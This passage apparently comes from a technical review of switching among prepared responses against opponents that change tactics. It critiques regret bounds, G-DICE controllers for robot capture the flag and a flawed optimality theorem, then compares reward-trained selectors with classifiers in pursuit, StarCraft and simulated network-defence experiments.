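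That last term leaves out the epoch length, L. For a suitable b to exist, L must grow roughly in proportion to log T, so the ℓ in that term should be ℓ log T. This changes the overall rate only by logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order √(ℓT) in the worst case, so TSMG is close to optimal in both T and ℓ.

The average loss per step is about √(ℓ/T), which shrinks to zero only if changes become rarer as the game goes on. If every phase lasts N steps, then ℓ = T/N, and the average loss stays of order 1/√N however long the game runs. Whether TSMG beats a good fixed policy then depends on the constants, which the bound doesn't give.

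DiGiovanni and Tewari compared TSMG with the same algorithm without change detection and with a version that resets on a fixed schedule, using T = 100,000, six phases and L = 2,500. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game, TSMG's regret grew roughly as √T, and in the grid game it was less than half that of either alternative. In Bach-or-Stravinsky, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, TSMG's regret grew almost in proportion to T, but was still lower than that of either alternative. A variant that detects changes by comparing the estimated parameters did better in that game, but has no proven bound.

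The theorem doesn't cover these experiments. The algorithm did not wait for the starting state before ending an epoch, because none of the games has a state that clearly satisfies the condition. The threshold b was also too high for the proof, which requires it to be less than half the difference between the opponent's policies. In the first two sets of experiments, the opponent put a weight of 0.85 on one of four strategies and 0.05 on each of the others, then moved the large weight to another strategy. Two such policies can differ by at most 1.6 on the scale of the test, so b had to be below 0.8. DiGiovanni and Tewari used 1.5, which they report gave a reasonable error rate in practice.

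The epochs are also long, so a detection delay of two epochs takes up 5,000 steps of an average phase of about 16,700. With the payoffs of the running example, if the agent earned nothing until it noticed the change, switching would beat R only in phases longer than 12,500 steps.

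## Optimising a team's switching rules before play

The selectors described so far belong to a single agent that holds all the evidence, but in a team of robots that can barely communicate, each robot has only part of it. In capture the flag, for example, one blue robot may have just met an attacker while another, deep in red's half, still sees only defenders, so the two have no common belief to update. Hoang and colleagues therefore build a switching rule into each robot's controller before play, rather than tracking a belief during it, and use simulated games to tune all the team's controllers together.

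### Macro-actions and controllers

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The team members share one reward, but each acts on its own observations. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs* that a team member can't summarise its history as a probability for each state of the game, as a single agent could, because it would also need its teammates' histories. Its policy has to depend directly on its own history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the general problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. Any exact algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time in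 the worst case.

Macro-actions make the problem smaller. A macro-action is a ready-made routine, such as "go to the left flank", with a rule for when a robot may start it, a low-level policy that steers the robot while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. *Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, by Amato, Konidaris and Kaelbling, adapted the idea from single-agent planning. A Dec-POMDP with macro-actions is called a MacDec-POMDP.

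Macro-actions take different lengths of time, so the robots choose new ones at different times. To evaluate a joint policy, the planner simulates the underlying game one time step at a time and adds up the rewards. At each step, only the robots whose macro-actions have ended choose again, after each receives a macro-observation summarising what it has just seen. This requires only a simulator, so nobody has to specify the probability that a robot reaches the left flank in twelve steps and meets a defender there.

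Using only the given macro-actions limits the choice of policies, so the best policy available may be worse than the best policy overall. Amato and colleagues note that adding every single-step action to the list would remove this limit, but planning would then be at least as hard as it was without macro-actions.

In capture the flag, a robot can move to a chosen point, patrol between three points, join a pincer attack, or tag an opponent in its own half. Its macro-observation consists of six yes-or-no values: whether it is in its own half, whether it sees the enemy flag, whether an opponent is close, whether an opponent is further away, whether a teammate is near, and whether a teammate is signalling a pincer attack. Hoang and colleagues report 128 possible macro-observations, but six yes-or-no values allow only 64.

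Each robot's response is a finite-state controller, which is a small graph. Every node selects a macro-action. When that macro-action ends, the macro-observation determines which link the robot follows to another node. With a two-node controller, a robot might patrol until an opponent comes close, then tag it and return to the patrol. The current node is the robot's only memory. Because the graph can contain loops, a few nodes are enough for a game of any length.

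Hoang and colleagues' printed formula for the links omits the macro-observation, so the next node depends only on the current node and macro-action. This must be a slip or a shorthand, because a robot with such a controller would change its behaviour at random times, whatever it saw, and could never detect a change of tactic.

### Searching for a good controller

To find good controllers, Hoang and colleagues use G-DICE, a search method from 2016. Omidshafiei, Agha-mohammadi and colleagues, in *Graph-based Cross Entropy Method for Solving Multi-Robot Decentralized POMDPs*, built it on the cross-entropy method, which Oliehoek, Kooi and Vlassis (2008), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Policy Search in Decentralized POMDPs*, had already applied to teams. G-DICE keeps a probability for every choice in the controllers, that is, for each macro-action at each node and each destination of each link.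 It usually starts with equal probabilities and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of complete controllers for the team from the current probabilities.
2. Evaluate each one, and reject any that score below the worst controller kept in the previous round.
3. Keep the best few, and count how often they made each choice.
4. Move each probability part of the way towards that frequency, so that the new value is α times the frequency plus 1 − α times the old value.

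At the end, the search returns the best controllers it has found. Suppose a node starts with four equally likely macro-actions, and six of the ten best controllers use "patrol" at that node. With α = 0.2, the probability of "patrol" rises from 0.25 to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.32. A larger α makes the search settle faster, but often on a worse policy.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested G-DICE on package delivery by two flying robots and one ground robot. With 13 nodes per controller, there were about 5.6 × 10^17 possible policies. G-DICE evaluated 100 policies in each of 100 rounds and found one with a value of 14.44, compared with 4.53 for an earlier heuristic search and 2.07 for random sampling. Two-node controllers had too little memory to earn any reward, since a delivery takes three macro-actions (pick up, carry, put down), but controllers with ten or more nodes did about equally well.

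Nobody knows how far 14.44 is from the optimum, because there are too many policies to check. *Scalable Accelerated Decentralized Multi-Robot Policy Search in Continuous Observation Spaces*, a 2017 follow-up, reports that G-DICE suffers from sample degeneracy and convergence problems. If the sampled controllers become nearly alike too early, the search is unlikely to find a better one.

### Linking the responses

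Planning has two stages. In the first, Hoang and colleagues run G-DICE against a simulator of each red tactic in turn. The response to each tactic consists of one controller per robot. Blue's planner receives only its own controllers' scores and has no access to the tactic's internal workings.

The second stage adds links from every node of each response to every node of the others. A robot can then switch from any node of its attacking controller to any node of its defending controller. With r responses of k nodes each, every robot has r(r − 1)k² such links. For four responses of ten nodes, that is 1,200 links per robot, and up to 64 times as many weights if each link depends on the macro-observation. G-DICE tunes only the weights w on the new links and leaves the responses unchanged.

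To tune them, blue needs something to play against. Hoang and colleagues model red in the same way, as a set of tactics joined by links, with weights u that determine when red's robots change tactic. If u is known, the second stage works just like the first. If it isn't, they assume a known distribution over u, draw m sets of weights from it, and look for the w with the highest average score against all m:

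L̂(w) = (1/m) Σ_i L(w, u_i).

The resulting selector has no explicit belief. Each robot's current node reflects what it has seen, and the tuned links determine what evidence is enough for a change. The robots still switch separately, so one may already be defending while another continues the attack. The tuning accounts for these mismatches because every simulated game includes them and their effect on the team's reward.

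In the terms used earlier, the result is a Bayes response, although Hoang and colleagues call it robust. They maximise an average over switching rules, which does not limit the loss against any one rule. In the running example, suppose the probability s that the opponent keeps its tactic from one round to the next is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The selector that follows the last report earns 2 + 6s, which is 7.4 in the first case and 5 in the second. Its average of 6.2 beats R's 6, so tuning on the average would choose it, even though R does better when s is 0.5 and so has the better worst case. A planner who wanted a robust response could maximise the lowest of the m scores instead.

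### The optimality theorem

Hoang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that they describe as a guarantee of near-optimality. Let L(w) be the true average score of w over the whole distribution of switching rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let w* be the setting with the highest L. G-DICE ends with a distribution q from which it draws settings, and L(q) is their average true score. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

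L(q) ≤ L(w*) + 2 √[ (ε + log(16m/δ)) / (2m − 1) ].

Here p is the uniform distribution over all settings that do best on the m sampled rules, and ε is an assumed limit on how far q is from p.

This inequality is true but doesn't guarantee near-optimality. Since w* has the highest score, L(q) can't exceed L(w*) for any q, so the theorem would hold even for controllers that leave every robot standing still. Near-optimality requires a limit on how far L(q) can fall *below* L(w*). The mistake may have arisen because the proof relies on bounds for losses, where an upper limit is the useful one, whereas L is a reward.

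Two steps in the proof fail. If they worked, it would be easy to reverse the inequality by treating 1 − L as the loss.

One concerns the PAC-Bayes bound, a standard result about randomised choices. It limits the difference between q's average score on the sample and its true average score. The limit grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from a reference distribution called the prior. This divergence measures how much the choice has adapted to the sample, so the prior must not have adapted already. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, state that the prior has to be independent of the sample. Hoang and colleagues use p as the prior, but p consists of the settings that did best on the sample. In the appendix they write that they are "pretending" it is the prior.

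There are ways to relax the condition, but none covers this case. Dziugaite and Roy allow a prior that depends on the sample if replacing one data point can change its probabilities only by a limited factor, and they add a penalty to the bound. Here, however, the set of best settings can change completely when one sampled opponent changes. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, show that a basic inequality still holds without a fixed prior, but it contains a term that must be bounded separately.

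The other faulty step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent results is likely to be from its expectation. Hoang and colleagues apply it to ŵ, the setting with the highest score on the sample, as if ŵ had been fixed before the sample was drawn. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, warns against this. The highest-scoring of many settings comes first partly by luck, so its score on the sample tends to be higher than its expected score.

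An example, which is not from the paper, shows that the reversed theorem is false. Suppose red has a million equally likely switching rules and blue samples 10,000 of them. One of blue's settings scores 0.9 against every rule. For each possible set of 10,000 rules, blue also has a setting that scores 1 against the rules in that set and 0 against all others. The settings whose sets include every sampled rule do best on the sample, where they score 1, but they average only 0.01 over all rules. If q is uniform over these settings, then ε is 0, and with δ = 0.05 the reversed theorem would limit the loss to 0.055, but the actual loss is 0.89.

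The assumption about ε is also much stronger than it looks, because the divergence of q from p is infinite if q gives any probability to a setting outside the best ones. A finite ε therefore means that G-DICE has found an exact optimum on the sample. When α is below 1 and all choices start with equal probabilities, G-DICE never reduces any probability to zero, so after any finite number of rounds q still includes some inferior settings, unless all settings are equally good. Hoang and colleagues point to experiments in which the sampling distribution approaches p, but Omidshafiei and colleagues describe a distribution that converges to a single optimal point.

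### A guarantee that does hold

A valid guarantee needs only Hoeffding's inequality and a finite list of candidates. Suppose blue lists N settings before it samples m switching rules. For any one setting, the probability that its average score on the sample differs from its true average by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the N settings is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to δ gives

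t = √[ log(2N/δ) / (2m) ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, all N sample averages are within t of the truth. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook from 2025, notes that such a bound applies to any rule for picking a candidate from the sample, because it covers all the candidates at once. For the setting ŵ with the best sample average,

L(ŵ) ≥ L̂(ŵ) − t ≥ L̂(w*) − t ≥ L(w*) − 2t.

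The middle step holds because ŵ does at least as well on the sample as w*. Blue therefore loses at most 2t compared with the best setting on the list. If the search returns a setting whose sample average falls short of the best by some amount, the bound increases by that amount.

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.46 for m = 100 and 0.046 for m = 10,000. Captures are worth plus or minus 500 points, so the scale from 0 to 1 covers at least 1,000 points in this game. With 10,000 sampled rules, the guarantee therefore allows a loss of 46 points. Blue would need about 1.3 million sampled rules to reduce that to 4 points.

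The size of the list matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the bound. With 5.6 × 10^17 settings, the number of policies in the package-delivery test, and m = 10,000, the limit is still only 0.094. This helps because N has to count every setting that the search could have returned. G-DICE may evaluate only 10,000 settings, but which ones it evaluates depends partly on the sample. In the counterexample above, the list is so long that 2t exceeds 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

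A planner can also hold back some sampled opponents for testing. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, a 2021 paper, similarly splits its data, using one part to choose the prior and the other to evaluate the bound. Here, blue could tune its controllers on one set of switching rules, then test the finished team on 10,000 new ones. With 95% confidence, the team's true average would be at most about 12 points below its test average on a 1,000-point scale. This puts a lower limit on the team's average score but doesn't show how much better another setting would have been.

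Neither guarantee extends beyond the distribution that blue assumed. Hoang and colleagues conclude that their policy is near-optimal against any strategy that switches between the basic tactics, but even a correct version of their theorem would cover only its average performance against the sampled kind of opponent, relative to other ways of linking the same responses.

### Results in capture the flag

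In the experiments, red had four team tactics for its three robots. In the first, all three defend, on the left, in the centre and on the right. In the second, the centre robot instead goes into blue's half to look for the flag. In the third, one robot defends in the centre and two go forward, one of which retreats if a blue robot comes near. In the fourth, all three attack, and one of them again retreats if a blue robot comes near.

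The table gives blue's average score over 1,000 simulated games for each pairing. In the "switching" column, each red robot independently changes tactic at random, with fixed weights. G-DICE tuned the combined controller against this switching rule.

| Blue's policy | All defend | Two defend | One defends | All attack | Worst of the four | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to "all defend" | 481 | 406 | 184 | 127 | 127 | 330 |
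| Response to "two defend" | 450 | 439 | 192 | 97 | 97 | 295 |
| Response to "one defends" | 296 | 139 | 374 | 190 | 139 | 264 |
| Response to "all attack" | 323 | 219 | 353 | 375 | 219 | 310 |
| Combined controller | 469 | 400 | 333 | 301 | 301 | 387 |

Against the switching team, the combined controller scored 57 points (17%) more than the best single response. The standard errors are about one point, so chance in the test games can't explain the difference.

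Against red teams that never switched, the combined controller did worse than the matching response every time, by 2.5%, 9%, 11% and 20%. It came second in two cases and third in the other two, and was 74 points behind against the all-out attack, although Hoang and colleagues say it came a very close second in most cases. The shortfall comes from not knowing the tactic in advance, and from any better switching rules the search missed.

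The worst-case column is arguably the stronger evidence for the method. The combined controller averaged at least 301 against every fixed tactic, while the safest single response fell to 219. Blue could also pick a response at random before each game. The best such mixture, calculated from the table, plays the response to "two defend" 31% of the time and the response to "all attack" otherwise. It guarantees an average of at least 288 against each of the four fixed tactics, which is 13 points below the combined controller's minimum, even though nobody tuned that controller for the worst case.

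The switching team was also harder to prepare for because its robots switched independently. They could combine their roles in 18 ways, and blue had prepared responses to only four of these. Some of the combined controller's lead may come from handling mixtures such as a left defender alongside two attackers, rather than from noticing changes quickly, but the reported scores don't distinguish between these effects.

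The standard errors also suggest that the scores mainly measure how quickly blue won. These errors range from 0.1 to 2.6 points over 1,000 games, so the standard deviation for a single game was at most 83 points. If red had captured the flag in even 3% of the games in any pairing, that pairing's standard deviation would have been at least 100. Unless each simulation was itself an average over several games, blue nearly always won, and a poor match between response and tactic mostly delayed the win.

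### Tuning on many switching rules

Hoang and colleagues then tested two combined controllers, one tuned on a single switching rule and the other on a sample of rules from the whole distribution, against six rules that were new to both. Depending on the rule, the first averaged 384 to 390 points and the second 386 to 394. Tuning on many rules added 0.5 to 1.3%, or 3.5 points on average. Four of the six differences are clearly larger than chance in the test games would produce, but the other two are only about one and a half standard errors. These standard errors leave out the variation between runs of G-DICE, which could easily be a few points.

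There was little to gain, because the controller tuned on one rule scored 387 against that rule and about the same against the six new ones. Either the new rules resembled the old one or the controller was insensitive to the differences. A harder test would include one red team that changes tactics every few seconds and another that changes once a game. Hoang and colleagues don't report how often the red team switched tactics, so their results can't be compared with the break-even point between detection delay and phase length.

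### The robot demonstration and the missing comparisons

The hardware demonstration used wheeled robots with cameras and laser scanners. Each blue robot ran an image-recognition program on its own computer to spot flags, teammates and opponents, and turned the result into macro-observations. In the game Hoang and colleagues describe, three blue robots played two red ones. One blue robot got past the left defender while another blocked the right defender, which let the third through. Two blue robots then found the flag and approached it from both sides. When the right defender came back, one of them retreated. The defender resumed its patrol without detecting the other blue robot, which took the flag.

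The game shows that the controllers run on real robots and can coordinate an attack from local views. It does not test switching, because red's robots followed fixed defensive tactics throughout and blue's followed a single response from the first stage.

The most important omission in the simulations is a single controller trained directly against the switching team. The combined controller had trained against the opponent in the last column of the table and the four single responses had not, so its lead may come as much from that training as from the library. A single policy can reproduce anything a selector does, so the argument for preparing responses first is that real searches are imperfect and work better when they start from good components. This is plausible for a search method known to settle too early, but testing it requires a comparison with equal numbers of nodes and simulated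 games.

The experiments also don't include a policy trained for the worst case or a red team that adapts to blue's play. Such a team might learn, for instance, that blue's robots are slow to return home and time its attacks accordingly. The 2019 paper by Amato and colleagues, which shares two authors with the capture-the-flag study, develops macro-actions further for cooperative tasks such as moving boxes in a warehouse, where no opponent changes tactics.

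## Learning from reward when to switch

The G-DICE search keeps the links that score well in simulated games, and the resulting controllers never estimate red's tactic. Reinforcement learning can train a selector on the same principle, using a neural network instead of a graph. The selector treats each response in the library as an action and plays many simulated games against the known tactics. Training makes the choices that led to higher returns more likely. The more common approach is to train a classifier that identifies the opponent's tactic, then play the response prepared for it. The argument for training on reward instead is that identifying the tactic and choosing a response are different problems.

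### Why the matching response can be wrong

In the running example, the matching response at a belief of 0.55 in T1 is B1, which averages 5.5 points a round, while R would earn 6. Choosing the matching response instead of R loses at most one point a round here, but the loss is larger when one mistake is much worse than another. If B1 lost 50 points against T2, it would average −2 even at a belief of 0.8 in T1, while R would still earn 6. Training a classifier for accuracy doesn't account for these differences, because it counts all wrong labels equally.

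Security games provide separate evidence that better predictions don't always lead to better choices. In these games, a defender spreads limited protection over several targets, and an attacker picks one. The usual method fits a model of the attacker, then computes the best defence against that model. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) instead trains the attacker model to maximize the defender's payoff. In tests with human subjects, this model gave the defender a higher payoff than the usual method did, even though its prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, was 2 to 20% higher.

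An agent that uses its belief to compare the expected payoffs of all its responses would also choose R at 0.55. If its belief and expected returns were exact, and those returns included the value of what it will learn later, no reward-trained selector could beat it. But in large games an agent can rarely compute either the belief or the returns exactly.

A second problem arises when the agent switches in the middle of a game. A best response maximizes J(π, π̄), which depends only on what π does after histories that can arise when π plays π̄ from the start. After any other history, a best response may do anything, and a learned one has had little or no training there. In capture the flag, a blue response trained to attack from the first second may never have encountered a position where a blue robot is at home beside an intruder. If it takes over from a defensive response in that position,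 it may play badly, even if blue has identified red's tactic correctly. A designer could reduce this problem by training each response from many mid-game positions.

### A pursuit game with nine responses

Kalanther and colleagues tested these ideas in a game where two drones chase an evader across a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles. One drone flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other flies at the evader's height, sees less, and is the only one that can capture it. The drones share everything they see, but they don't know where the evader is going. The game ends when they catch it, when it reaches its destination, or after 100 steps.

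The library comes from level-k reasoning, a model of players who think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, and each higher level is a best response to an opponent one level below:

π_k maximizes J(π, π̄_{k−1}), and π̄_k maximizes J̄(π_{k−1}, π̄),

where J̄ is the evader's return. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020) had built levels for a pursuit game in this way, starting from players that choose their headings at random. Here the level-0 evader mixes random moves with the shortest path to its destination. Evader levels 0 to 8 serve as the tactics, and pursuer policies 1 to 9 are the responses to them.

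Kalanther and colleagues compared three selectors, each of which can change the response at every step:

- The offline classifier learned to name the evader's level from games in which the pursuers kept one response throughout. During play, it selects the response that matches the level it names.
- The on-policy classifier works in the same way, but it learned from games in which its own guesses had determined the pursuers' responses.
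- The reward-trained selector learned by reinforcement learning which response to play, with no need to name the level.

The reward-trained selector earned 19.8% more reward than the offline classifier and 11.2% more than the on-policy one, so the on-policy classifier earned about 8% more than the offline one. Some of that difference may come from the amount of data, since the reported settings list about 4 million steps of play for the offline classifier and 40 million for the on-policy one. But the offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps, while the on-policy classifier's generally kept rising. That pattern would be expected if switching led to histories missing from the offline classifier's training data.

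The reward-trained selector often did not play the matching response. Late in the game, it chose that response no more often than a random choice among the nine would. But when the pursuers used one response from the start, the matching one had a win rate 32% higher on average than the others.

### The delayed oracle

To test whether the classifiers' mistakes explained the gap, Kalanther and colleagues built a delayed oracle. For the first d steps, a classifier chooses the pursuers' responses. The oracle then reveals the evader's true level, and the pursuers play the matching response to the end. The pursuers' return fell rapidly as d increased, and for long delays it was below that of the reward-trained selector. Kalanther and colleagues conclude that the matching response is often a poor way to continue a game begun with other responses.

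The test is weaker than it looks, because the return would fall below the reward-trained selector's even if every response worked perfectly when it took over. As d approaches 100, the oracle has no time left to help, so the return must approach the classifier's own, which was already lower than the selector's. A rapid fall could mean that the responses continue badly, but it could also mean that early mistakes let the evader get away. A better test would stop each game at step d, reveal the level, and play all nine responses from the same position. If the matching response often did worse than the others, that would show it continues badly.

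The comparison with classifiers also leaves out an obvious alternative, a rule that keeps the belief but weighs the returns. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, call their version Q-Mixing. Before play, the agent learns Q_k(o, a), the expected return from taking action a after observation o against opponent policy k, and then playing the best response to k. During play, it chooses the action with the highest value of

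Σ_k b_k Q_k(o, a),

where b_k is its belief in policy k. The rule's flaw is that each Q_k assumes the agent will respond perfectly to policy k from the next step on, so it gives no credit to actions that would help identify the opponent.

In a game where two players gather apples and can briefly remove each other from play, Q-Mixing with a fixed belief that three opponents were equally likely did better than a policy trained directly against an even mix of them. Adding a classifier to update the belief raised the average further but made results much more variable, which Smith and colleagues attribute to classification errors. They also trained a single network, the same size as one response, to imitate the fixed-belief version. It did about as well, so in that case the separate responses, though useful for training, were not needed during play.

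### Compared with a single policy

Kalanther and colleagues also trained a single policy directly against the whole range of opponents, which the capture-the-flag study did not do. This policy chooses the drones' moves itself, has a memory of the game so far, and learned from 40 million steps. The reward-trained selector, which switches among prepared responses, reached about the same return with 60% fewer steps.

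That count leaves out training the library, which took 17 runs of 20 million steps each, nine for the pursuers and eight for the evader. Kalanther and colleagues argue that both methods need the evader levels, and that building these also produces the pursuer policies. This is a fair point for level-k libraries, where each side's policies are built from the other's. It does not apply if the opponent's tactics are known from the start, as red's were in capture the flag. Training nine responses would then take 180 million extra steps to save at most 24 million.

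Since the evader keeps one level for the whole game, the results don't show how quickly a reward-trained selector would detect a change of tactic. Training one to do so would be fairly simple, since the simulator could draw a new level partway through some games. But the selector would then be tuned to the simulator's switching rule.

In *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried the classifier approach with two evaders and two responses. The classifier was 98% accurate in training but slow to reach the right answer in play, which they attribute to training it on games in which the pursuers never switched. The table shows the pursuers' win rates with and without switching. The averages, which are not from the paper, assume that both evaders are equally likely.

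| First response | Switching | Against evader 0 | Against evader 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to evader 0 | No | 80% | 3% | 41.5% |
| Response to evader 0 | Yes | 80% | 28% | 54% |
| Response to evader 1 | No | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Response to evader 1 | Yes | 18% | 45% | 31.5% |

Switching gained 12.5 points when the pursuers began with the response to evader 0 and lost 3.5 points when they began with the other response. All the percentages are consistent with 40 test games per pairing. If so, the loss could easily be chance, while the gain is about twice its standard error.

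### Earlier selectors trained on reward

Learning the responses and the selector from reward goes back at least to DRON, a network that He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) trained on soccer and quiz games in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, several expert networks each estimate the value of every action, and a gating network weights their estimates according to what the opponent has done so far. The experts and the gate learn together, so nobody has to specify the opponent's tactics in advance. A simpler version feeds the opponent's past behaviour and the state of the game into one network.

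The soccer opponent chose an attacking or a defensive mode at random before each game. Rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The last column is the average of the two scores.

| Agent | Against attack | Against defence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attack only | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| Trained against defence only | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.12 |
| Trained against both, no opponent features | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.65 |
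| DRON, one network | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.68 |
| DRON, gated experts | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.68 |

He and colleagues emphasise that DRON comes close to the best achievable reward against both modes. The fixed policy trained only against attack does too, losing very little against defence. An agent that always knew the mode and played the matching policy would average 0.70, so identifying the mode was worth about 0.01 in this game. Even a good selector can't gain much when one policy is nearly as good as the best response to every opponent. Also training the gated version to predict the opponent's mode did not raise its reward.

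There was more to gain from modelling opponents in the quiz game. Players hear a question word by word and can interrupt to answer, earning 10 points if right and losing 5 if wrong. Against opponents drawn from records of human players, the gated version averaged 1.29 points a question, compared with 0.95 for a network without opponent features. The largest gain came against players who answered very late, when it is better to wait for more clues. Against them, the gated version averaged 0.56 points a question, while the plain network lost 1.01.

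In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a much larger game. Their program had 25 build orders, complete plans for which units to produce and when to attack. Every five seconds, a network with memory estimated the chance of winning after switching to each plan available against that opponent. The program switched only if doing so raised the estimate by at least 0.01, and normally not in the first six minutes. The network first learned from 2.8 million games with switches at random moments, so it learned how well each plan does when adopted midway, which it couldn't have learned from games played with one plan throughout.

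Switching raised the win rate against the training opponents from 79% to about 88%. Against two programs held out of training, it rose from 39% to about 60% and from 56% to about 71%. These opponents were complete programs by other developers and could change plans during a game. In some versions, the network also learned to predict the enemy units it couldn't see. Its predictions were sensible, but they made no clear difference to the win rate.

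The 79% is an average over good and bad starting plans, not the score of the best fixed plan, because Gehring and colleagues started games with every available build order in turn. Some of the gain must therefore come from abandoning a plan that was wrong from the start. An agent that chose one good plan for each opponent and kept it might also have scored well above 79%.

### Two known attackers

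Identifying the opponent worked better in one case from network defence. In the CAGE Challenges, a program defends a simulated company network of 13 machines. One attacker, B-line, knows the layout and heads straight for a critical server. The other, Meander, explores the network as it goes. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the entry that won the first challenge. It has one response for each attacker and a selector, trained on reward, that chooses between the responses at every step. All scores are penalties, so the best possible score is zero.

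| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 |
| Response to Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 |
| Random choice | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.60 |
| Reward-trained selector | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 |
| Selector told the attacker | −10.70 | −6.12 | −8.41 |

The reward-trained selector did as well as one that knew the attacker from the start. Choosing at random did worse against B-line than either response alone. A random choice made once per game would average about −25, so the worse result fits the idea that a response can do badly when it takes over midway through a game.

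For the second challenge, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, compared this kind of selector with two simple ways of identifying the attacker. One is a hand-written rule that classifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different machines in the first four steps. The other learns to match each sequence of four observations to an attacker. Both identified the attacker correctly every time, while the reward-trained selector chose the matching response in only 30% of steps against B-line and 43% against Meander.

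With the same pair of responses, the identifiers scored better on average than the reward-trained selector against both attackers at every game length tested. In 100-step games with the stronger pair, the rule averaged −13.1 against B-line and −17.3 against Meander, while the reward-trained selector averaged −13.1 and −21.2. Neither objection to matching matters much here, because the attacker never changes, the defender is certain which attacker it faces after four steps, and the matching response takes over almost at the beginning.

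Matching would be risky before those four steps are over. The new response to B-line averaged −270 against Meander, while the response to Meander averaged −25 against B-line. Based on average scores for whole games, a defender that had to choose one response at the start should use the one for Meander unless it was about 95% sure of facing B-line.

The quality of the responses mattered at least as much as the selector. The new response to Meander, used alone, averaged −21.3 over the two attackers, while the complete system from the first challenge, with its selector and both old responses, averaged −33.0 in the same environment. Neither study includes a single policy trained against both attackers. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the entries to the second challenge and judged that systems with a selector over several policies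 were more capable than single learned policies. But the entries also differ in many other ways, including how much work went into them.

### When a model of the opponent helps

Several recent experiments test how much a player benefits from information about its opponent. In *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), a study of pursuit and evasion, neither side has much of an advantage when neither models the other. Either side gains an advantage when it is given a module that models its opponent.

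*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) measured how much information about an opponent's code helps language models that write game-playing programs. Five models each wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents and had five rounds to improve them. In different runs, a model saw only the rules, a reconstruction of the opponent's code inferred from its behaviour, or the real code. For every model, the reconstruction raised the win rate and the real code raised it further. Models that did badly without the information gained most from it. Stronger models found good counter-strategies by trial in the later rounds, which reduced the advantage of knowing the code. Because the opponents were fixed, what a model learned by trial stayed valid.

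*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) compares two learners in a game where two players race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only a few squares around them. One learner gets an extra input, a map of where the opponent is probably heading, and the other does not. On a map with scattered food, when training went well, the extra input added 0.41 to 0.64 items a game against the opponent used in training, where an even split is 3.5 items each. It added 0.31 to 0.52 against a food-seeking opponent that the learner had not met, but at most 0.12 against an opponent that followed the learner to deny it food. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this last opponent's goal depends on what the learner is about to do, which the learner already knows. On a map with plentiful food, the extra input also added little once training succeeded, because losing one item matters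 little when another is close by.

They then blanked out the map after training. In the games with the shortest range of vision, the advantage of 0.64 became a deficit of 0.47, so the learner had been relying on the map during play. With a training method that often failed for the plain learner, much of the advantage remained without the map, so the module had mainly made training more stable there. The results come from three training runs per setting. The learner had also never seen a blank map before, which may account for part of the drop. The map also summarises up to 50 past observations that the plain learner did not receive in that form, so some of the benefit may come from better memory rather than from predicting the opponent.

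## Opponents that switch in answer to the agent

In most of the experiments so far, the opponent's changes of tactic did not depend on the agent's behaviour. An opponent that watches the agent can exploit the agent's delay in recognising a tactic.

### How an opponent exploits a recogniser

Suppose the opponent in the running example can see which response the agent used in the last round. It always plays the tactic that beats that response, which is T2 after B1 and T1 after B2. The agent needs d rounds to recognise a change. When it moves to the right response, it earns 10 for one round. The opponent then changes, and the agent earns nothing for the d rounds it takes to notice. Its average per round is

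10/(d + 1),

or 2.5 when d is 3. R would earn 6. Even with d = 1 the agent gets only 5, so an agent that waits to see a change before answering it can't match R here.

The agent does better against an opponent that responds more slowly. If the opponent takes e rounds to respond to the agent's change, the agent averages 10e/(d + e), which is above 6 only when e is more than 1.5d.

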